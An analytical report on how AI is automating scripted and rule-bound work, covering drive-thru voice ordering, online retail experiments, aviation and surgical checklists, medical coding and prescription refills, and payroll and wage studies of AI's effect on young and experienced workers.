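| Taco Bell | More than 890 restaurants in 38 states (July 2026) | Employees stepped in on 30% of AI orders in 2025 |
| Bojangles | More than 400 restaurants (2025) | Employees stepped in on 3% in 2025 |
| Wendy's | Expanding | Employees stepped in on 33% in 2025 |
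| Checkers & Rally's | 1.1 million orders a month; more than 360 drive-throughs planned by March 2027 | Orders needing an employee halved since January 2026 |
| McDonald's | Five test restaurants (June 2026); American rollout from 2027 | Company reports accuracy above 90% |
| Chick-fil-A | None | Chief executive has ruled it out |

The Taco Bell count comes from *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026), and the Checkers & Rally's figures come from *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (PYMNTS, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported the five McDonald's tests, which use a new system developed with Google. The intervention rates come from The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*, which is very favorable to Hi Auto, the supplier of the Bojangles system. The rates are based on 120 visits by mystery shoppers posing as customers. With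 perhaps 40 visits per chain, the difference between Taco Bell and Wendy's is too small to distinguish from chance, but the gap between those two chains and Bojangles is too large to be chance.

All these chains script their order-takers, so scripting can't explain why one system needed help ten times as often as another. The supplier, the menu and the restaurant's equipment are more likely reasons. Scripting also can't explain why Chick-fil-A, whose staff are well known for answering thanks with "my pleasure", has ruled out AI drive-thru ordering. Its chief executive wants people to keep taking orders because he considers human contact central to the chain's hospitality (Betz, 2026, *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering*).

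### How well the AI takes orders

The best recent evidence is Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study*. In June and July 2026, Intouch's shoppers made 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice AI. The AI took at least part of the order on 92 visits, and a person took the whole order on the other 28. The AI completed 77 orders from start to finish, which is 84% of the orders it handled and 64% of all 120.

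Customers received the right order on 90.8% of visits, up from 82.5% at AI restaurants the year before. The average across all 13 chains in the main study, where nearly all visits were ordinary ones, was 89.3%. This suggests that AI restaurants are now about as accurate as others, but it is weak evidence of how accurately the AI takes orders. The 90.8% equals 109 of the 120 visits, so it probably includes orders that people took. The kitchen can also pack the wrong food after the AI has understood the order correctly.

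The AI didn't make service faster. Visits averaged 5 minutes 14 seconds at AI restaurants and 5 minutes 15 seconds at the same chains in the main study. The AI did keep to the script better when it came to suggesting extra items, which shoppers heard on 79.2% of visits to AI restaurants, about 20 percentage points more than at the same chains in the main study. Employees skip this suggestion when the queue is long or the customer sounds annoyed, which may be a lapse or good judgment. Nearly three in ten shoppers had to repeat part of their order to the AI.

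Published completion rates conflict. PYMNTS cites a QSR Magazine report that AI at these same three chains completed only 40% of orders without an employee, while Intouch Insight's counts imply 84%. Either the two figures are based on different definitions or one of them is wrong. By either figure, employees were still handling a substantial share of these highly scripted conversations five years after McDonald's began its trial.

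The slow automation of drive-through orders counts against one half of the scripting prediction, that AI automates scripted work earlier. In the same five years, AI went from suggesting lines of code to doing much of a programmer's work, which has no script. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because programming pays far better and a restaurant has to install equipment at every site. Drive-through orders are also a harder test of scripting than written refund requests, because customers speak over engine noise. They suggest that noise and speech can delay automation by years even when the words are simple.

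### Staffing at the drive-through

McDonald's expects its voice agent to free at least 50 hours of labor per restaurant each week, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). At $15.15 an hour, the median pay of cashiers in restaurants and bars, those hours are worth about $39,000 a year per restaurant. Across 13,600 restaurants, they would total 680,000 hours a week, or 17,000 full-time jobs. But this is the company's forecast for a system that five restaurants were testing in June, and restaurants might not cut the hours they free. They could use them to serve more cars.

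Taco Bell says workers at its AI restaurants quit less often. That is plausible if order-taking is the most stressful part of the job, but the restaurants that received the AI first may also have had better managers or newer buildings. None of these chains has published a comparison of staff numbers before and after introducing AI ordering, so we can't tell whether it displaces workers.

Burger King is also using AI to enforce a script on its employees. Durbin (2026) reported that the company was testing headsets in 500 American restaurants with an AI voice called Patty, which can recite recipes, warn managers about low stock and track how friendly employees are to customers. Employees still do the job, but AI gives their employer more control over how they do it.

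### Experiments in online retail

AI can do more of the work in an online shop, which has no counter and no road noise. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomized experiments that a large international shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The platform gave some customers (or, in one experiment, products) a version of a service that used generative AI, and left the others with its usual practice. The experiments ranged in size from about 30,000 customers to more than 13 million.

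| Work | Who or what did it before | Effect of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions before a purchase | Nobody | Sales up 16.3% |
| Translating customers' searches | Conventional software | Sales up about 2–3% |
| Writing product descriptions | People, though nearly half the platform's own products had little or no text | Sales up about 2–3% |
| Writing notifications for phones | One or two employees for several hours a month | No clear effect on sales |
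| Writing titles for Google ads | Sellers | No clear effect on sales |
| Contesting chargebacks (customers' demands to reverse a card payment) | Sellers, then three to five outsourced workers | Success rate up 15% |
| Customer service chats in other languages | Filipino agents writing in English | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

The largest effect came from work that nobody had been doing, which was answering customers' questions about the platform's own products before they bought. These customers used to get an automatic reply that no service was available, because the platform reserved its few agents for problems after a sale. The AI answered the questions without human help. The 16.3% therefore measures the effect of getting an answer instead of none, and doesn't show that AI sells better than a person would.

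The platform replaced little labor with AI. The AI product descriptions appeared above the human ones, and the Filipino agents kept their jobs and got an AI translator. Native-speaking agents would have cost about three times as much, so the AI may have prevented some hiring, but the platform had already mostly avoided hiring them. The AI most clearly replaced labor in chargebacks, where it took over work from the few outsourced employees. They had answered most cases with general templates because they had no time to write individual arguments. The AI could write an argument for each case, and it won more cases than they had.

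In that job, the script was a poor substitute for individual attention, and AI did better partly by abandoning it. AI also replaced the script for the notifications, producing nearly 2.7 million different messages instead of about 2,000 standard ones, although this did not clearly increase sales. A company may have scripted a task only because it couldn't afford to have people treat each case separately. When AI makes individual treatment cheap, the company may automate the task and drop the script at the same time.

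Managers chose the seven kinds of work because they looked promising, so other tasks might have shown smaller gains. Most of the experiments lasted between a day and two months, and Fang and colleagues measured sales rather than employment. The platform had more than 60 AI applications by 2025, and some later ones may have replaced more people.

In the autumn of 2023, the platform's AI was already answering varied, unscripted product questions by itself, while McDonald's was still struggling to automate scripted order-taking. The stakes differed, because the online customer would otherwise have received no answer, while the McDonald's customer would have been served by a competent employee. But typed questions seem to have been easier to automate than spoken orders, regardless of scripting.

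### When the job is partly physical

When AI takes over half of a worker's job, a restaurant still needs someone to do the other half. A restaurant might have three employees on a quiet afternoon. One cooks, one packs the food, and one takes orders, collects payment and hands bags through the window. If AI takes the orders, somebody still has to stand at the window. At dinner the restaurant has nine employees, and one of them only takes orders. If AI does that job, the manager can schedule eight people instead.

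The same AI using the same script thus saves one worker's labor in the evening but none in the afternoon. McDonald's estimate of 50 hours a week, about seven a day, would fit savings concentrated in the busy hours. As with telephone exchanges, the size of the operation matters more than the wording of the script, because only a busy restaurant divides the work enough for one person to spend a whole shift talking to customers.

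In partly physical jobs, scripting therefore predicts which tasks an employer will try to remove better than it predicts how many workers the employer will need. Even for tasks, it is a useful guide only if we also ask whether someone or something else can do the physical part. Customers could take over scanning, but a language model can't fry food, and cooks' observed exposure was zero despite their timed procedures. That could change if robots become cheap and dexterous enough for a kitchen. They would probably be easier to introduce in a chain that has already fixed the position of every tool and the timing of every step than in a restaurant where each cook works differently, so scripting may yet matter more for the cook than it has for the worker on the headset.

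## Checklists in aviation and medicine

Fast-food workers keep much of their scripted work because it has to be done by hand. Airline pilots also follow written procedures for most of a flight, and automatic systems already do much of the flying, yet every airliner still has two highly trained pilots. If a fixed procedure were enough to make a job easy to automate, pilots should have been among the first workers replaced.

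### Scripts and checklists

A checklist is written for people who already know the job, whereas an employer writes a telemarketing script so that it can hire people who wouldn't otherwise know what to say. A pre-takeoff checklist may include confirming the flap setting, but it doesn't explain what flaps do or which setting suits a short runway on a hot day. It keeps experts from forgetting steps they have done many times. It also coordinates the crew, because one pilot typically reads an item aloud and the other checks it and answers, so both know the aircraft's state.

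A simple test is whether an untrained person could do the job with the document in hand. A new telemarketer can read out a sales script after a few days' training, but a passenger holding the takeoff checklist can't fly the plane. Some documents, such as the procedure for an engine fire, fall in between. It specifies the first actions in order, much as a script would, but the pilots still have to recognize the emergency and decide where to land.

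Cockpit checklists go back to a crash in October 1935. Boeing was demonstrating a new bomber, the Model 299, to the US Army when the plane stalled just after takeoff, and two of the men on board died. The crew had forgotten to release a lock that holds the control surfaces still on the ground. The pilot was one of the Army's most experienced, so more training would hardly have helped. Army pilots then wrote short lists of things to check at each stage of a flight, and the bomber went into service as the B-17.

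Employers mostly write scripts to save on wages and training, but they introduce checklists because mistakes have serious consequences. Those consequences also make them careful about handing the work to a machine. A researcher who only counted written procedures would put pilots and telemarketers in the same group, although a telemarketer's script may predict early automation and a pilot's checklist late automation.

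### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization brought the idea into operating rooms in 2008. Its checklist has 19 items in three phases, which *Implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist in Switzerland* compares to takeoff, cruise and landing. Before the anesthetic, for example, the team confirms who the patient is, where the surgeon will cut, and how much blood the patient may lose, but the checklist doesn't specify how to perform the operation.

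The first trial took place in eight hospitals around the world. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, according to *Evaluation of a countrywide implementation of the world health organisation surgical safety checklist in Madagascar*, and *Surgical checklists* reports a 36% drop in complications. But the trial compared patients before and after the hospitals adopted the checklist, so other improvements over the same period could account for part of the change.

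Later results were mixed. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* notes that neither deaths nor complications fell significantly when hospitals across Ontario adopted checklists, but the Chilean hospital it studied cut patients' odds of dying by almost 30%. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical deaths in Scotland fell by 36.6%. Scottish hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a larger safety program, so it may deserve only some of the credit. Still, deaths among non-surgical patients showed no similar improvement, which makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely explanation.

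*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, found that the checklist did not consistently reduce complications after surgery. According to the review, the checklist is supposed to help directly, such as by making sure that the patient gets antibiotics on time. Going through it together is also supposed to improve communication and teamwork, whose failures cause most surgical errors.

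Software could take over much of the first function by checking the patient's record and warning staff if nobody has given the antibiotics. The second function depends on people stopping to talk to each other. Staff lose that benefit if they tick the boxes without talking, which may be one reason the results vary so much. They would also lose it if a machine completed all 19 items by itself.

### Why airliners still have two pilots

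Long-distance airline crews once included a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer, but most airliners designed since the 1980s need only two pilots. The flight engineer spent much of the flight watching instruments and following procedures, so the loss of that job fits the scripting prediction well. Reducing the crew from two pilots to one has proved much harder.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency requires two pilots at the controls on commercial flights in any jet, and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers want an exception called extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that each pilot can rest, and the exception could reduce how many are needed.

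EASA paid for a study of whether flying with one pilot at the controls while the other rests would be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They assumed that the resting pilot would be away for about two and a half hours, and found several problems.

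The most serious problem is that the lone pilot might fall ill, and medical examinations can't predict more than half of these cases. In one simulation study, a colleague took an average of 90 seconds to notice that the pilot was ill. A colleague can see sweating or a strange command and ask what is wrong, while sensors that track the eyes, heart or brain are less accurate. Software could look for illogical commands, but it would probably detect the illness later than a colleague would, because even a healthy pilot may give no commands for long stretches of the cruise.

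A lone pilot also has nobody else to catch mistakes. Rutten and colleagues expect that aircraft systems could cross-check some predictable tasks, but not every situation that matters, so the pilot would have to check the rest of the work alone. This part of their analysis is closest to the scripting prediction, since a machine could take over the predictable checks.

Waking the second pilot doesn't solve the problem at once, because people can stay groggy for up to 35 minutes. In the simulator, grogginess had no visible effect on performance, but crews had trouble working as a team again after an interrupted rest. The lone pilot also has to stay strapped in, and the planned time alone is longer than the average time healthy pilots go between toilet visits, which is a little over two hours.

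Most of these problems come from leaving one person alone. An aircraft with no pilot wouldn't have them, but its software would have to handle every emergency, including those that have no checklist.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equal safety. This is weaker than proof that the idea is unsafe, partly because manufacturers hadn't given them details of their planned systems. The study also found little economic case for the change. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training, and the researchers expected no net benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. So automating only part of the flight may save little, even though pilots are highly paid.

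### Reduced crews in 2026

EASA accepted the result and decided that new cockpit technology must first be proven in aircraft with two pilots. In January 2025 it had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the rulemaking task, which now concerns "smart cockpits", as on hold.

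The American regulator also moved toward larger crews in 2026, though for much smaller aircraft. Effective September 29, it ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*).

AI is entering the cockpit as an assistant. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA's first proposed AI rules cover systems that help people or work alongside them. At a September conference, the agency showed one that organizes information and compares options for the crew when they make a decision. Its developer stresses that the pilot still decides. In June, EASA extended its preparatory work to more advanced automation, including operations where no human user is present.

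Pilots' unions claim part of the credit for the delay. In *RCO Update*, an article for the American pilots' union ALPA, Francis (2025) recalls talk of an Airbus A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026. The union lobbied against the idea, and 190 members of the House of Representatives and 35 senators signed letters supporting two-pilot crews. In December 2026 the ITF, an international federation of transport unions, joined the campaign, as it announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

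The unions have jobs to protect, and the safety study gave EASA enough reason to wait. But pilots also have more political influence than most people who work from a script. Few telemarketers or drive-through workers could get 35 senators to sign a letter.

### Medical coding and prescription refills

Medical records coding has strict rules but lacks most of these barriers. After a patient's visit, a coder reads the doctor's notes and picks a standard code for each diagnosis and treatment. Long manuals specify which code applies, and the insurer uses the codes to decide what to pay. Medical record specialists, the occupation that includes coders, have one of the highest observed exposures.

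Coding differs from flying in so many ways that comparing the two can't show which difference matters. Prescription refills are a closer comparison. When a patient runs out of blood pressure tablets, the pharmacy asks the clinic for approval, and someone checks the drug, the dose and the date of the last examination. Like coding, this work is mostly text and rules. The entries in the table are judgments about typical cases.

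| | Medical coding | Prescription refills | Airline flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Detailed | Detailed for routine cases | Detailed |
| Mostly text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time to catch a mistake | Often weeks | Until the patient takes the drug | Sometimes seconds |
| Worst likely result | Wrong bill or a fraud penalty | Injury or death | Many deaths |
| Who normally has to approve | Whoever the employer chooses | A licensed prescriber | Two licensed pilots |

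Eloundou and colleagues gave the task of authorizing prescription refills their highest exposure score. Anthropic agreed with this rating, but when it introduced its measure of observed exposure, it had not seen anyone use Claude for the task.

Coding and refills differ mainly in the possible harm and who has to approve the result, so the difference in use is what one would expect if liability held AI back, though it doesn't prove that. Anthropic mentions several general reasons why use falls behind what is feasible, including legal limits, special software and human verification, but doesn't say which of them apply to refills. Clinics usually handle prescriptions inside their own records system, which could by itself explain the absence. Some may also use another company's AI.

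### What liability adds

Liability can stop an employer from automating a task that AI does very well. In this invented example, AI saves a clinic $3 of staff time on each coded record and each refill. It makes a mistake in one record out of 50, and each mistake costs $40 to correct, an average of $0.80 per record, so the clinic gains $2.20 per record. With refills, AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000, but each one costs $1 million in damages, an average of $10 per refill. The clinic therefore loses $7 per refill, even though the AI makes mistakes 2,000 times less often with refills than with coding.

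Doctors also make dangerous mistakes, and if they made them as often as software does, replacing them wouldn't increase the total harm. It could still change who pays for that harm. A doctor who approves a refill has malpractice insurance, while a clinic that lets software decide may have to pay itself or dispute with the software company who should pay.

A licensing law is a stricter barrier because it applies however accurate the AI is, but legislators can repeal it at any time, even if the technology hasn't changed. Until they do, a clinic can have AI prepare each refill and a doctor approve it. That counts as augmentation, but it might still take most of the work away from the staff who used to prepare the requests.

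### Scoring feasibility and risk together

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, tried to build this barrier into an exposure score. They used O*NET to break 923 occupations down into 2,087 detailed activities. Four language models rated how feasible each activity is for AI, from 0 to 3, and how much harm a failure could do, from 1 to 5. A typo has a risk of 1, a lawsuit 4, and a danger to life or the loss of a license 5. Each combination gives an automation score:

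| Feasibility | Risk 1–2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: a language model alone is enough | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2: the model needs tools such as web search | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1: the employer must connect it to older systems | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0: a person has to take part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They then combined the scores in two steps:

Task score = lowest score among the task's activities

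Occupation score = sum of (task's share of total importance × task score)

Suppose a refill consists of looking up the record (feasibility 2, risk 2) and authorizing the drug (feasibility 3, risk 4). The activities score 0.7 and 0.3, so the whole task scores 0.3. If the models had rated the risk of authorizing at 5, the task would score 0.

Only 41 occupations, or 4.4%, scored 0.60 or more, while 51.4% scored below 0.30. Dishwashers and oral surgeons both scored zero. Data scientists scored highest at 0.71, followed by editors and mathematicians, with typists fourth at 0.68 and data entry keyers at 0.65. The top scorers therefore include both loosely and tightly scripted jobs. They all involve work on text or data in which mistakes rarely injure anyone.

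The low scores for dangerous work partly reflect an assumption, since Gao and Huang chose the penalties themselves. They tested looser and stricter penalties, and the ranking hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.98). They take this as a sign that the result is robust, but it also suggests that the order depends mostly on the feasibility ratings rather than the exact penalties. Those ratings already account for some liability, because the models were instructed to give a 0 to activities that involve critical legal or moral decisions.

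The raters are a bigger weakness. All four were small models released in 2024, but they had to assess what AI could do in 2026. A panel of 31 experts checked only 100 of the activities. The experts' ratings correlated strongly with the models' on feasibility (0.88) but much less on risk (0.53 for managers and legal specialists, 0.57 for technical experts). Where the models' ratings differed most from each other, the managers and legal specialists gave an average risk rating of 2.86, compared with 2.51 from the models. Gao and Huang kept the models' ratings, arguing that the penalties already allow for human caution.

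The models also rated each activity without knowing the occupation. An activity that appears in several jobs therefore gets the same risk rating in all of them, even if a mistake is harmless in one and fatal in another. Gao and Huang suggest recalibrating the penalties with insurance settlements. Settlement data could also improve the risk ratings if researchers matched the claims to occupations.

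## Employment and pay where knowledge is written down

Payroll and wage records cover far more jobs than studies of call centers or cockpits, but they don't show whether an employer scripted the work. Economists have tested the related question of whether AI has hurt workers more in jobs that rely on codified knowledge than in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge includes scripts, but it also includes much of what people learn in law school. The tests measure employment and pay, which may change after automation, so they can't show which work AI automated first.

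### Young workers in exposed jobs

In the August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of firms in ADP's payroll records from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, mainly using Eloundou and colleagues' scores.

The study found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed group. For workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, compared with 110 if those jobs had grown like the others. That shortfall of 21 out of 110 is the study's main figure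 of 19%, up from 15% by the same measure in July 2025.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. As in call centers, the gap among young workers came from weaker hiring rather than more departures. Base pay differed little with exposure, although the records leave out bonuses and overtime.

The 19% is the shortfall in young people's employment in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, not an estimate of jobs lost. If each group employed 100 young people and ten of them took less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones, the numbers would become 90 and 110, a shortfall of 18%, although everyone would still have a job. Such a shift seems to have happened on a large scale, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%.

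The gap is also much smaller in national data. In ADP's records, young workers' employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's large annual survey, the difference was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points). They differ most for education, health and public administration, where young people in the national survey did better in the more exposed jobs. ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the 19% may not apply to the whole economy.

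### Automated and assisted use

Exposure scores don't distinguish automation from augmentation. Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude do, because they classify people's use of it as automating a task or helping with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues entered both kinds of use into one regression across more than 600 occupations:

Employment growth = a + b₁ × automated use + b₂ × assisted use + b₃ × overall use

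The table shows how many percentage points of employment growth went with an increase of one standard deviation in each kind of use.

| Age | Automated use | Assisted use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

For automated use, only the estimates for the two youngest groups are statistically significant. For assisted use, the estimate for ages 41 to 49 is significant and the one for older workers is borderline. With Anthropic's later data, the estimate for the youngest workers is −8.4 instead of −9.8. Young workers have done worst where AI tends to do the task itself, as one would expect if AI were displacing them. The regression doesn't show whether scripted jobs attract more automated use than others.

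Conversation data also depend on who uses Claude. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American jobs but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business conversations. Yin and Ogut built a related exposure score from each kind of data and used each score in the same employment regression. In every release that reported both kinds of data, switching from consumer to business data reversed the sign of the result.

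This is a serious problem for scores based on how much people in an occupation use Claude. It is probably a smaller problem for the share of their use that is automated, which doesn't rise just because an occupation has many users. That share still depends on which workers use Claude and what they use it for. It is somewhat reassuring that the later data Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, which combine consumer and business traffic, give a similar estimate.

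### Two indices of knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI hurts young workers because it replaces the codified knowledge they bring from school and makes tacit knowledge more valuable. To test this, they built an index of each kind of knowledge.

Their paper gives two descriptions of how the indexes were built. According to the main text, the codified index is based on the formal education an occupation requires, supplemented by O*NET items such as mathematics, law and data analysis. The tacit index is based on required work experience and on-the-job training, supplemented by items such as coaching and resolving conflicts. According to the appendix, the language model GPT-5.4-mini rated 7,514 job titles and descriptions from 1 to 10 for each kind of knowledge. Its instructions included a list of O*NET items the researchers had already sorted into codified and tacit. The researchers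 averaged the ratings by occupation and classed an occupation as high or low depending on whether it was above the average for all workers.

Under both descriptions, "codified" mostly means "learned in formal education". The sorted list shows how much this differs from scripting. The last column is a judgment about typical employers.

| Item | Counted as | Do employers script it? |
|---|---|---|
| Law and government | Codified | Seldom |
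| Programming | Codified | Seldom |
| Processing information, such as coding and checking records | Codified | Often |
| Customer and personal service | Tacit | Often, in call centers and fast food |
| Handling complaints and negotiating | Tacit | Partly |

A lawyer would score high on codified knowledge, although nobody scripts the lawyer's arguments. Customer service counts toward tacit knowledge, even when a telephone agent reads every sentence from a screen. Some of the most scripted jobs could therefore be among those the theory predicts AI will not replace.

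The raw results fit the theory. Since November 2022, employment of the youngest workers has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers has grown faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. Controlling for the share of workers with a college degree made the codified result statistically insignificant, but the tacit result remained.

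The data therefore can't separate an effect of codified knowledge from other changes in graduate jobs. They still show that experienced workers gained ground in jobs that people learn by practice. This doesn't imply that scripted workers lost ground, because a job can involve little tacit knowledge without having a script.

Controlling for education also halves the study's broader result. In the firms with records back to 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and the control shrinks that gap to 9 points. If AI replaces what people learn in college, the control removes part of AI's effect and 18 is closer to the truth, but 9 is closer if the pandemic harmed students' education or employers wanted fewer graduates for some other reason. The gap also appears in occupations where few workers have a degree,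 which probably include most scripted jobs, so a weak market for graduates can't fully explain it.

### What employers pay for schooling and experience

If AI makes codified knowledge cheap, employers should also pay less for it. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, tested this with about 656,000 earnings reports from a US government survey, running from 2018 to June 2026. They estimated how much more people earned for each additional year of schooling, then compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter:

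Effect = (return after ChatGPT − return before) in exposed jobs − (return after − return before) in less exposed jobs

Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% higher pay in exposed jobs. That premium then fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to the premium in less exposed jobs. For someone with four more years of schooling than a colleague, the pay advantage would shrink from about 30% to 28%.

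The return to experience changed less uniformly. The value of another year rose by 0.26 points for people about three years into their careers, hardly changed at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 points at twenty-five. Levy Yeyati and colleagues think that easy access to written knowledge makes judgment more valuable, and people acquire judgment fastest early in their careers. Late in a career, more of a person's experience may concern tools and routines that AI has made obsolete.

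This study supports the idea that AI lowers the value of codified knowledge, but it too uses schooling to measure that knowledge. Fewer beginners are getting into exposed jobs, and if those who do are unusually able, early experience could appear more valuable than it is. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite another 2026 paper that used the same survey and found the education premium rising. They think the treatment of very high earnings affects the result. The survey doesn't record exact earnings above a limit, and its method for handling them changed in 2023. The limit affects 11.5% of observations in exposed jobs and 0.7% in less exposed ones.

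### Jobs where experience earns little

An economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used a measure closer to deskilling. Davis, in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, calculated an experience premium for 205 American occupations:

Experience premium = (experienced workers' pay − entry-level pay) / entry-level pay

If an employer has redesigned a job so that a newcomer soon does it as well as anyone, the employer has little reason to pay more for experience. The median pay premium for experience is 40%, but it is below 10% for fast-food cooks, ticket agents and dry cleaners, and above 100% for lawyers, insurance underwriters and credit analysts.

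Exposure to AI alone had no relationship with wage growth after 2022. Davis then let the effect of exposure vary with the premium. In simplified form, the regression is:

Wage growth = a + b × exposure + c × (exposure × premium)

The effect of one standard deviation more exposure is therefore b + c × premium. Where experience earns no premium, wages grew 0.28 percentage points less. At the median premium, the difference was 0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero. At the 90th percentile, wages grew 0.2 points more. In this linear model, the estimated effect changes from negative to positive at a premium of roughly 50%.

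Davis's explanation builds on Autor and Thompson's distinction between the expert and inexpert parts of a job. Textbook knowledge is the expert part for a new graduate but the inexpert part for someone with twenty years' practice, who can hand it to AI and spend more time on the rest. In a job with little to learn from practice, AI can replace experienced workers as easily as beginners.

This is the wage evidence that comes closest to supporting the idea that AI hurts workers more in deskilled jobs. The effect is small, however, and average wage growth in these occupations was about 2.2 points higher after 2022 than before the pandemic. A flat pay scale also doesn't prove that a job has a script, because it can have other causes, such as a minimum wage or a union contract. The estimate has little bearing on fast-food cooks, whose exposure to language models is close to zero. It is more relevant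 to ticket agents and similar desk jobs.

Part of the pattern could come from changes in who is employed. Suppose a firm employs four beginners at $50,000 and six experienced people at $90,000, for an average of $74,000. If it stops replacing beginners and two leave, the average rises to $80,000 even though nobody got a raise. This effect is strongest where the experience premium is high, so weak hiring of young people would make AI appear to raise wages in the same occupations where Davis found a positive effect.

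### Weakening before ChatGPT

All these studies compare the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but unemployment risk in exposed jobs was rising before then. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) estimated this risk for 22 broad occupational groups from monthly unemployment insurance claims between 2015 and October 2025. In the more exposed groups, it began to rise in early 2022 and leveled off after the release.

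Interest rates are one possible cause, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022. Exposure after ChatGPT's release appeared to have a large effect when Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their analysis, but it explained almost none of the remaining variation once they allowed rates to affect exposed occupations more than others.

Unemployment claims miss many young people, because someone who has never had a job usually can't file one. The researchers therefore examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT came out, graduates of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes. They were also getting fewer well-paid jobs of other kinds, so the problem wasn't specific to AI. Job advertisements seem to have started falling early too. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*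 cites a study by Iscenko and Millet in which postings in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

Frank and colleagues also used university syllabi to estimate how much graduates had studied material that language models can handle. After ChatGPT's release, graduates who had studied more of it found jobs sooner, and they earned more if they entered highly exposed occupations. These results are evidence against a general collapse in the value of codified knowledge, but the effects were small and the latest syllabi date from 2017.

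Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that there was an earlier decline but think it explains only part of the gap. In their data, exposed jobs for young people boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed jobs by mid-2020. That gain had disappeared by November 2022. If the decline had only been a correction, it should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years, to about 17 points below the earlier level, even after interest rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

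They also controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, which left their estimate almost unchanged. That control may be weak because it relies on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. It could miss the effect of expensive borrowing on software companies, for instance.

ChatGPT can't have caused a decline that began months before its release. Interest rates are a less convincing explanation for the later widening, especially in 2025 and 2026. AI may well account for some of the widening, but none of these studies can reliably estimate how much.

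### Routine work and AI exposure

Jeong's *Cognitive-Level Heterogeneity in the Employment Effects of Routine Intensity and AI Exposure* found that routine office jobs have done better than other office jobs since 2022, the opposite of what we would expect if scripting made jobs more vulnerable. He used US survey data from 2003 to April 2026 and routine scores from language models, similar to Jeong and Lee's. After removing each occupational group's pre-2023 trend, he estimated how employment varied with routine intensity, then did the same for AI exposure. He analyzed mainly mental and mainly physical work separately.

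| | More routine jobs | Jobs more exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly mental work | Did better than their trend suggested | Did worse |
| Mainly physical work | Did worse | No clear difference |

The decline of routine physical work probably continues an older trend driven by robots and other machines, as Jeong points out. Among mental jobs, the more exposed ones lost ground, as one would expect if AI were displacing people, but the more routine ones surprisingly gained. Exposure and routine intensity are almost unrelated within this group (a correlation of 0.12), so neither result simply follows from the other.

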